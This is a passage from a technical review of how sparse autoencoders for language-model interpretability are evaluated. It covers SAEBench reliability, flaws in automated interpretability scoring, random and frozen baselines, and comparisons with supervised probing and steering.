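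The other change is that sae-probes uses cross-validation to choose the strength of the penalty on a probe's weights. The penalty keeps the probe from fitting accidental patterns in the training texts. Cross-validation tries several strengths and keeps the one that works best on held-out parts of the training data, so the result depends less on a single arbitrary setting.

With $k = 1$, the standard deviation falls from 0.009 in the original to 0.001 in sae-probes, a larger drop than the number of datasets alone would explain. With $k = 5$, it falls only from 0.003 to 0.002. The two versions differ in both respects, so these figures don't show how much each change contributes. The artificial tasks are also more like the original test than like sae-probes, so the evidence that sae-probes tracks the truth is indirect. On the similar Matryoshka SAEs, sae-probes separated the variants clearly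 at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ but not at $k = 2$, 10 or 16.

### How far to trust the audit

Chanin seems to have run SAEBench correctly. He compared nine of his average scores for the narrower Gemma Scope SAE with SAEBench's own published scores, and eight agreed to within 0.012. The exception was SCR with $N = 500$, one of the noisiest scores.

Other parts of his evidence are weaker. He trained all his SAEs for real language models on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. He used one training seed for each of the four long runs and three for each Matryoshka variant, and three is the minimum for separating a real difference from luck. The truth test covers more SAEs, but they differ mainly in design and L0, so a metric's correlation could rise or fall just because the metric responds to L0.

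The artificial data is also built on the assumption that every feature is a single direction, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the data partly by noting that it reproduces results from real models, including Matryoshka's high SAEBench scores. That argument is somewhat circular when Chanin uses the same data to judge SAEBench. Still, a metric that ranks a perfect dictionary below a third of the imperfect ones has a problem even if the data is unrealistic.

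Karvonen and colleagues, who built the suite, reported some earlier evidence against TPP in their March 2025 update. They compared SAEs trained on the final version of Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy with random weights. The SAEs from the final version generally scored significantly higher, except on TPP. They cautioned that the TPP scores are hard to compare because the probes were much less accurate on the random model to begin with.

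Chanin's SAEBench co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to the audit. They had already acknowledged in 2025 that some of their metrics were relatively noisy and that sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range. Chanin also found that the suite's RAVEL code crashes with version 5.6.2 of Hugging Face's Transformers library unless the user patches it.

### Consequences for earlier rankings

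SAEBench's main finding, that Matryoshka SAEs do best at moderate L0, has less support than it first appeared to, because two of the five metrics on which they led were SCR and TPP. Chanin didn't audit a third, absorption. But Matryoshka SAEs also led on RAVEL and on both ground-truth scores in the artificial data, although the hierarchy in that data may favour them. So the finding probably holds, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

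The evidence that wider dictionaries make concepts harder to detect depends more on which test is used. On the original sparse probing test with $k = 1$, the narrower Gemma Scope SAE beat the wider one by 0.034, well above the noise for averages of five evaluations. But on sae-probes, which covers many more concepts, both SAEs scored 0.763, also with $k = 1$.

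## Automated interpretability scores

An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a short written description. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for single neurons. Researchers then applied it to SAEs, whose latents are too numerous to check by hand. Most versions have four steps:

1. Run text through the language model and the SAE, and record where each latent is active.
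2. For each latent under test, show a language model (the explainer) texts on which the latent is active, and ask for a description of one or two sentences.
3. Give the description and a set of new texts to another model (the judge), and ask it to predict the latent's activity.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activity, and average the results over latents.

The judge's task varies. In detection, it decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. In simulation, it predicts the latent's activation strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. SAEBench uses detection. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, describe its score as the share of correct predictions but call it "average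 precision", which normally means a different measure.

### A score computed by hand

Suppose the explainer describes a latent as "cooking recipes", but the latent really responds to any instructions with measured quantities. The judge sees ten invented texts:

| Text | Latent | Judge's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | active | active |
| Soup recipe | active | active |
| Cake recipe | active | active |
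| Instructions for mixing paint | active | inactive |
| Chemistry experiment | active | inactive |
| Football report | inactive | inactive |
| Rental contract | inactive | inactive |
| Love poem | inactive | inactive |
| Weather forecast | inactive | inactive |
| Python code | inactive | inactive |

Eight predictions are correct, so accuracy is 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active texts and the accuracy on inactive ones:

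$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{5} + \tfrac{5}{5}\right) = 80\%$$

The two measures agree here because half the texts are active. Other test sets give the same description very different scores:

| Test set | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The ten texts above | 80% | 80% |
| 45 easy inactive texts instead of 5 | 96% | 80% |
| 5 inactive texts about restaurants, 3 judged wrongly | 50% | 50% |
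| 5 active texts that are all recipes | 100% | 100% |

With 45 inactive texts, a judge that always answered "inactive" would have 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy corrects for the share of negative examples, but not for their difficulty. The case in the last row could easily occur in practice if recipes activate the latent most strongly and the researcher tests only the strongest activations.

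Some papers report AUC, the probability that the judge rates a random active text above a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. If the judge gives only yes-or-no answers, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

### What has to match between papers

Two papers' scores are comparable only if the judge's task, the text collection and the following choices are the same in both. Several of the examples come from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which also reviews earlier studies.

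- **Explainer and judge.** Larger explainers write descriptions that score higher. Smaller judges lower detection and fuzzing scores.
- **Prompts.** Van der Ben and colleagues' detection prompt tells the judge to answer 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", although detection texts have no labelled tokens. A clearer prompt might give different scores.
- **Activation strengths.** An explainer that sees only the strongest examples tends to write a specific description that doesn't cover weaker activations.
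- **Negative examples.** Their share affects plain accuracy, and their difficulty affects every measure.
- **Latents.** Rare latents often drop out because the text sample contains too few examples. For an SAE on Apertus-8B, an open Swiss language model, van der Ben and colleagues sampled 2,000 latents to get about 250 that were active on their texts, so the scores describe roughly an eighth of the sample.
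- **Accuracy measure.** Plain accuracy, balanced accuracy and a correlation are on different scales.

The wider Gemma Scope SAE from the previous section scored 0.839 on SAEBench's test. Van der Ben and colleagues report an average detection score of 0.655 for one of SAEBench's own Pythia-160M SAEs. The language models and accuracy measures also differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the dictionaries.

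### How much the pipeline affects the score

Van der Ben and colleagues tested SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 latents per experiment. They varied one choice at a time:

- four text collections: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code;
- five random draws of ten texts from each latent's 100 most strongly activating ones;
- two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini;
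- four wordings of each description, the original and three paraphrases.

For comparison, they also scored three SAE designs (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU) with everything else fixed. To measure how consistent each latent's score was, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score when the pipeline changes. The ICC is 1 if each latent always gets the same score, and they treat values below 0.5 as poor. The results for Pythia-160M were:

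| Source of variation | Share of variance, simulation | Share of variance, detection | ICC, detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 38% | 60% | 0.15 |
| Random draw | 50% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Explainer | 5% | 11% | 0.75 |
| Wording | 4% | 8% | 0.82 |
| SAE design | 2% | 1% | – |

For simulation, the paper's main text gives different shares from the table, 59% for the draw and under 7% for design, but the draw still ranks above design. The shares in the table add up to about 100%, so they leave out the differences between latents. On Apertus-8B, design accounted for 15% of the variance in detection scores, still far less than the 46% for the text collection.

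Some of the variation between text collections is legitimate, because a latent for programming terms should behave differently on code and on Wikipedia. That doesn't explain variation between random draws from the same collection. One latent received nearly identical descriptions in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so the test needs to be repeated even when the descriptions agree.

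The ICC for detection is probably low because each latent was tested on so few texts. With ten active and ten inactive texts, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation across latents was only 0.05 to 0.06, so a single answer could move a latent a long way up or down the ranking. More test texts per latent would probably raise the ICC.

An SAE's average score can be reliable even when the scores for single latents aren't, because much of the noise cancels out. Average detection scores in the five draws ranged only from 0.611 to 0.629, and Chanin's repeated SAEBench evaluations also gave stable averages. Noise is a bigger problem when picking the ten best-scoring latents. For detection, the top tens from different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

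For simulation, even the averages varied widely across the five draws, from −0.12 to 0.52. The published simulation prompt may partly explain this, because it specifies one number per text, although the paper describes simulation as a prediction for every token. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, they computed each correlation from far fewer numbers than the standard method uses.

The differences between SAE designs were small and inconsistent. On Pythia-160M, the largest was 0.44 standard deviations, between Matryoshka and ReLU on simulation, but those two differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same judge throughout, so their results don't show how scores vary with the choice of judge.

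### Good scores without a description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied whether the way researchers build the test examples reveals the answers. He started with 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random latents of an SAE on GPT-2 small. Each example is 17 tokens long, and the latent activates most strongly on the middle token in 91% of the active examples. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the text or the description, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language-model judges.

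Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks on inactive examples were actually in random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the judges in only about half the runs. But a rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969. Inactive examples had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for active ones.

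The current version of delphi, an open-source library for automated interpretability, has a different flaw. It marks position 24 in every inactive example, but only 4.3% of active examples have a mark there. The rule "yes unless position 24 is marked" is therefore right on 95.7% of active examples and 100% of inactive ones, a balanced accuracy of about 97.8%. Chen gives a general limit for any rule that uses only the marks:

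$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D)$$

$D$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks on active and inactive examples, meaning the largest difference in how often any pattern of marks occurs in the two groups. If the distributions are the same, $D$ is zero and no such rule can do better than chance.

Chen also found that the explainer had already been shown 10 of delphi's 50 test examples for each latent, so those 10 don't test the explanation on new text. SAEBench doesn't have the problem with marks because it gives its judge unmarked texts.

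Judges don't necessarily use these shortcuts. In Neuronpedia's data for 50 latents, the middle-token rule and the correct answer differed on only 16 examples per judge, and the judges mostly answered those correctly. It is less clear whether they respond to the number of marks.

Chen also ran the simulation with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a given set of answers. On 49 latents, its average correlation was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred snippets and 0.331 on ordinary text cut at random positions. The two rankings of latents were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The snippets may inflate scores more than they change how the latents rank, although the two sets of texts also differ in length and in the share of inactive examples.

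### Latents that miss texts matching their description

Detection usually draws its inactive examples at random, so few of them fit the description. A latent described as "mentions of watermelon" can get a perfect score even if it is inactive on half the texts about watermelons, because the test may contain no texts from that half.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests directly whether a latent is active on new texts similar to those that activate it. For each latent, GPT-4.1-mini was given 15 text snippets on which the latent was active and asked to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it is active. The method doesn't use a description of the latent, so a bad description can't lower the sensitivity score.

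The researchers sampled 10,000 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, and 2,061 passed their filters. The filters removed latents with too few examples and those that often became inactive when the researchers shortened the texts. Of the remaining latents, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24.

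Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. To check, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 62 failed texts with the originals, without telling them which texts were generated. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real examples, so most failures seem to come from the latents.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries became wider across seven SAE variants. This fits the evidence that feature absorption increases with width. But the filters removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million, so the comparison covers a smaller and possibly less typical share of the wider dictionaries.

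### Mixed meanings and duplicates

A latent can also respond to things that its description leaves out. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random test sample may mention neither. The description "mentions of Socrates" would then appear perfect, because the judge would correctly predict that the latent is inactive on every text.

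In their alternative test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), the judge has to put three texts with low, medium and high activation in the correct order. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. To check the test, they wrote a correct description for each of 80 artificial latents and a wrong one that swapped strong and medium activations. The correct description scored higher in all 80 cases under DAME, but in at most 22 under the yes-or-no tests.

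Zhang and Wang also argue that an average over latents gives too little weight to those that contribute most to the SAE's output. They define the dominance of latent $i$ on an input as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i = \frac{|z_i|}{\sum_j |z_j|}$$

Across more than 600 SAEs, the quarter of latents with the highest average dominance scored 61.8% on DAME, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and depends on the SAE design. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK, but in JumpReLU and Gated SAEs the most dominant latents scored slightly higher than the rest. The dominance formula also ignores the length of decoder vectors, so when these lengths differ, it may not identify the latents that add most to the reconstruction.

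The usual score also doesn't detect duplicates, because it tests each latent separately. Two latents with nearly the same decoder direction can both have accurate descriptions. Zhang and Wang counted pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had on average 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active latent.

In one SAE on Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found a latent that responds to "the" and another that responds to words such as "their" and "whose". The latents' decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the residual stream had similar effects on the model's predictions. The first latent was active 316 times in the test data and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times, so their descriptions would suggest two separate concepts. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding.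 It differs from absorption because the latents divide up the contexts for one direction.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, combining three language models, five designs and six levels of L0. They compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with how well its latents could steer the model's output. A judge rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the intended concept ($C$), how well it followed the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), and the steering score is the harmonic mean:

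$$\text{Steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. The averages for the three language models were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2.

The rank agreement between interpretability and steering, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was therefore also better at steering about 65% of the time. At an L0 of about 50, $\tau$ was 0.54, but it was close to zero or negative at 520 and above. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar L0, the average $\tau$ was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Part of the overall agreement may therefore arise because L0 affects both scores.

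A weak relationship is unsurprising, since steering depends on the decoder directions, which the interpretability score ignores, as Chanin's shuffling test showed.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This roughly doubled the average steering score, to between 0.29 and 0.40. They report that interpretability no longer predicts steering after this selection, based on a $\tau$ of −0.07 between interpretability and each SAE's *percentage improvement* in steering score. An SAE can have a large percentage improvement simply because it started with a low score, so this $\tau$ doesn't show whether more interpretable SAEs steer better after the selection.

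### The score as a cheap filter, and proposed repairs

The best argument for the automated interpretability score is that it takes few resources to compute. Van der Ben and colleagues ran their experiments on Pythia-160M in roughly a day, with about 24,000 calls to language models and no GPU of their own. They argue that description-based methods can cover millions of latents, which tests that intervene in the model currently can't.

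The score also seems to work reasonably well as a first filter. In Tian and colleagues' sample, 94% of latents that scored at least 0.9 were active on more than half of the new texts. A low score is weaker evidence, because many latents with low scores but high sensitivity looked interpretable when the researchers inspected them. The score has a more basic weakness as a measure of a whole dictionary, because SAEs trained on language models with random weights also score well.

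Most of the proposed fixes add a check to the existing procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws. They suggest caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the best-scoring latents overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. These thresholds suit a researcher choosing individual latents. Someone comparing whole SAEs also needs to know how much the average scores vary between draws.

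Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the description. Another useful control is to give each latent another latent's description. On ordinary text, this lowered Jev's average correlation from 0.331 to 0.013, so its score did depend on the descriptions. For fuzzing, Chen proposes drawing the marks in inactive examples from the same distribution as those in active examples, though he hasn't tested this.

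He also recommends cutting texts at random positions and keeping the start marker when computing activations. When he recomputed activations for Neuronpedia's snippets, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it.

Zhang and Wang recommend reporting results separately for dominant latents and checking those latents for duplicates. Researchers could also report sensitivity alongside the usual score. Tian and colleagues' method could improve detection too, because the generated texts on which a latent stays inactive would make much harder negative examples than random web pages.

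## Comparison with random dictionaries and supervised methods

A sparse probing accuracy of 72% is hard to judge alone. Guessing would give 50% and single coordinates of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream about 65%, and a dictionary of random directions might do nearly as well as the SAE. Comparing an SAE with random dictionaries, or with SAEs trained on the activations of an untrained language model, helps show whether it has learned anything. An SAE that has learned a lot can still do worse than a simple classifier, so deciding whether it is worth using also requires comparing it with other methods for the same task.

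### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one component held at or near its random starting values. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its starting value, so only the encoder and the biases learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above.
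- The frozen encoder keeps the encoder directions random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The data, its order and the other settings were the same as for ordinary SAEs. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| | Explained variance | Probing, $k = 1$ | Probing, $k = 5$ | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
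| Trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the paper's headline comparisons, the baselines score 0.79 on explained variance against the trained SAE's 0.85, 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, while the explained variance and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder. The interpretability score probably comes from the soft-frozen decoder too, although the main text gives it as 0.88. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on all four measures. The soft-frozen decoder is 6 points behind on probing with one latent, and the frozen decoder is 17 points behind on editing. With five latents, the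 probing error rate is 15% for the trained SAE, 20% for the frozen decoder and 28% for the soft-frozen decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues claim that their baselines match trained SAEs, which is stronger than their significance tests support. They tested two SAE designs at three sites (layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B), comparing each trained SAE with five baseline variants. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds per SAE, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the other 19 comparisons.

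The editing score is also nearly uninformative at two of the three sites. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it leaves the other facts about a city alone. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, one group of frozen SAEs failed to learn, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, but still had an editing score of 0.485, against 0.527 for trained SAEs. The evidence that a frozen baseline can edit as well as a trained SAE therefore comes from one layer of one model.

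Random dictionaries perform as well as they do partly because the encoder can choose from so many directions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an example from outside language, using vectors that summarise satellite data. In one dataset, 16 directions picked for each input from 1,024 random ones explained 78% of the variance, compared with 70% for the 16 best fixed directions, found by principal component analysis. In a second dataset, the random directions explained 54%, the principal components 52%, and a trained SAE about 92%.

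### Which part of the SAE a metric tests

Interpretability and probing scores are computed without the decoder, and an SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder. Its probing score of 0.69 therefore doesn't show that random latents work well for probing.

The frozen encoder is a better control for these two metrics, and it does clearly worse than the trained SAE on both. Its probing score of 0.638 is 8 points below the trained SAE's and about the same as that of single coordinates of the residual stream. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

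### Does the soft-frozen decoder still learn?

The soft-frozen decoder produces the most surprising results, and an obvious objection is that it isn't really random. Korznikov and colleagues describe the changes it makes as "vanishingly small adjustments", but a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If $\mathbf{r}$ is a latent's starting direction and $\mathbf{g}$ is a feature's direction perpendicular to it, the latent can learn

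$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{g}.$$

The latent's similarity with the feature is then 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent can move a long way towards the feature.

The paper tests stricter limits, and the results show how much this freedom matters. The first row below is the frozen decoder with the same kind of starting directions, drawn uniformly at random. The frozen decoder in the earlier table explained more variance because its random directions followed the covariance of real activations.

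| Lowest similarity allowed | Largest turn | Explained variance | Probing, $k = 1$ | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (trained) | any | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Turning the decoder directions by 18 degrees closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the trained decoder, and turning them by 37 degrees closes 84%. Editing improves in the same way, so the objection is largely right. After 10% of training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance, and its directions also had similarities of around 0.8 with their starting directions. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore more like an SAE that stopped training early than a random dictionary.

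Korznikov and colleagues also calculate a chance of less than 1 in $10^{315}$ that any latent can reach a given feature's exact direction. This is correct for an arbitrary direction, but a latent can be useful without being exact. Still, hardly any latent in a soft-frozen dictionary can have a similarity above about 0.7 with the feature it is supposed to represent, and the dictionary edits as well as a trained one on RAVEL. A high RAVEL score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

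### A test with 3,200 planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from 20 of them on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, how often a feature appeared ranged from about 3 activations per million to about 6 per hundred. All four designs then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

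The share of features recovered understates how well these dictionaries would do on a typical activation. If the recovered features are exactly the most common ones, then 7% to 9% of the features account for 50% to 59% of all feature occurrences, and 43% account for almost 99%. But a researcher looking for a rare feature, such as one related to a dangerous behaviour, would still have little chance of finding it with the three weaker designs.

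The paper treats this as an easy test because real features are also correlated, but interference between features makes it hard in one respect. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, an absent feature typically appears to have about 0.45 times the strength of a present one ($\sqrt{20/100}$). With 160 active in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the figure would be 0.26.

Training settings may also have contributed. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst. In the benchmark's own paper, Matryoshka did best on a similar but not identical score. So I wouldn't treat 7% to 9% as a fixed property of three designs. It is safer to conclude that dictionaries that explain 71% of the variance can have very different recovery rates.

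*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) provides some direct evidence that trained decoders contain useful structure. In a small experiment, a slower dictionary learning algorithm started from a TopK SAE's decoder, and the dictionary's similarity to the true features rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within 5 rounds. When the algorithm started from a random dictionary, the similarity began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

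### SAEs trained on untrained language models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies that had either the weights from before training or random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a further control, they replaced each token's starting vector in a trained model with fresh noise, so a token got a different vector each time it appeared.

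On the largest model, fuzzing scores were similar for trained and random weights. The noise control scored close to chance, so the judge is unlikely to have relied on how the test marked tokens, the flaw Chen found in the current version of the same scoring library. Explained variance was also similar in many settings. Random weights did relatively worse in small models such as Pythia-70M. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2.

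A network with random weights still carries information about which token it received. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one latent responded to "trainers" and another to "papers", and such latents are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has low entropy. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. The trained Pythia-6.9B also had some latents that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to describe.

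The interpretability score therefore gives full credit to latents that merely identify words. It can also be similar for SAEs that differ greatly. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and a $k$ of 4 reconstructed activations much worse than the standard ones but had similar scores. According to a comment in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. The SAEBench team's comparison on Pythia-1B showed that other metrics better distinguish trained models from random ones.

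### Do SAEs learn little, or do the metrics miss it?

The results from frozen baselines and untrained models could mean that SAEs learn little beyond what random directions and word identity provide, or that they learn a lot that the usual metrics can't detect.

The evidence is against the strongest version of the first explanation. Fully freezing a component lowers the scores that depend on it, and the entropy results show that SAEs on trained models capture something learned in training. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and Heap and colleagues say something similar about theirs. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to the frozen baselines.

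How much SAEs learn is less clear. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the single-latent probing scores of a random encoder and a fully trained one differ by only about 8 points. Most new designs claim improvements much smaller than that difference, so single-latent probing, which has noise of a point or more, is unlikely to detect them.

### Probing with labelled data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help researchers who have labelled data. They collected 113 binary classification datasets, on which they later based the sae-probes test. For each text, they took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents whose activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines applied five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, to the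 raw activations.

For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Choosing the method on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried harder settings that they thought would favour SAEs, with as few as 2 training examples or with one class making up as little as 5% of the data. In these settings the procedure picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but average performance still didn't improve meaningfully.

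Validation data is unreliable when its labels are wrong or the test texts are of a different kind. For these cases, Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. They flipped up to half the training labels, and separately tested on altered texts, such as translations. Logistic regression did better on average in both cases.

Readable latents should have an advantage on unfamiliar texts, because a researcher can remove the irrelevant ones. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, one of which responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent that a language model ranked as most relevant raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. This is an improvement, but over a probe that had generalised badly.

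SAEs had also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations, identifying faulty datasets and detecting properties spread over several tokens, but stronger baselines using simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes its results as "substantially more negative" than those in the team's earlier post.

Some of the disagreement with more positive studies comes from the choice of baseline. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE classifiers beat classifiers that used only the last token's activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that SAE classifiers that combine information from all tokens lose much of their advantage when the baseline can also use all tokens. They add that this doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the models, data and classifiers also differ.

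In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task: detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also take little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment", although Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and the one with 113 datasets, so the two aren't fully independent.

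### Steering and editing

SAEs also did worse than simple baselines at steering a language model's behaviour in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues. The best method was to put the instruction in the prompt. MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, tests whether a method can locate the variables a model uses in a known computation. A supervised method did best, and SAE latents were no better than single neurons.

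CLaS-Bench, by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), tests whether a method can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means, a simple method, subtracts the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another and adds the result to the model's activations. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the method scored 84.5 with residual stream activations and 42.3 with SAE latents, on a measure that combines whether the answer is in the chosen language with whether it is relevant.

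The result shows that one complete procedure beat another, but not how much of this 42-point gap comes from the SAE. The residual stream method used layer 20 and the SAE method used layer 25, so the layer could account for some or all of the gap. Both used a steering strength of 5, but equal strengths change the activations by equal amounts only if the vectors have the same length. Running both methods at the same layer, with added vectors of the same length, would show the SAE's contribution.

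### Discovery without labels

Nearly all these comparisons use concepts chosen in advance, and the supervised methods get labelled examples of them. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label. A linear probe can't do this, because training it requires labels. So if an SAE is worse than a probe at detecting French text, that is little evidence about whether it would reveal an unexpected pattern.

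The evidence for this defence is weaker than the argument for it. Kantamneni and colleagues list three earlier successes. Marks and colleagues (2024) used SAE latents to find and remove bias in classifiers. Smith and Brinkmann (2024) found undesirable features in a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. When labelled data was scarce, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) stopped a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) more effectively than the baselines did. Each study examined one example, and the baselines varied in quality. The third is also a test of control, since the researchers knew in advance what they wanted to prevent.

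Simple methods did about as well as dictionaries at finding spurious correlations and faulty datasets, which are also discovery tasks. Papers that defend dictionaries as discovery tools should therefore compare them with discovery baselines, such as clustering, searching the texts by meaning, or asking a language model to read a sample and list what stands out.

It also matters whether the aim is to learn about the texts or about the model. An SAE trained on an untrained network can still sort texts by the words they contain, which may be enough for exploring a collection of documents. But a latent that would appear just as readily in the untrained network would mislead someone who wants to know what a language model has learned.

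## Whether two dictionaries contain the same features

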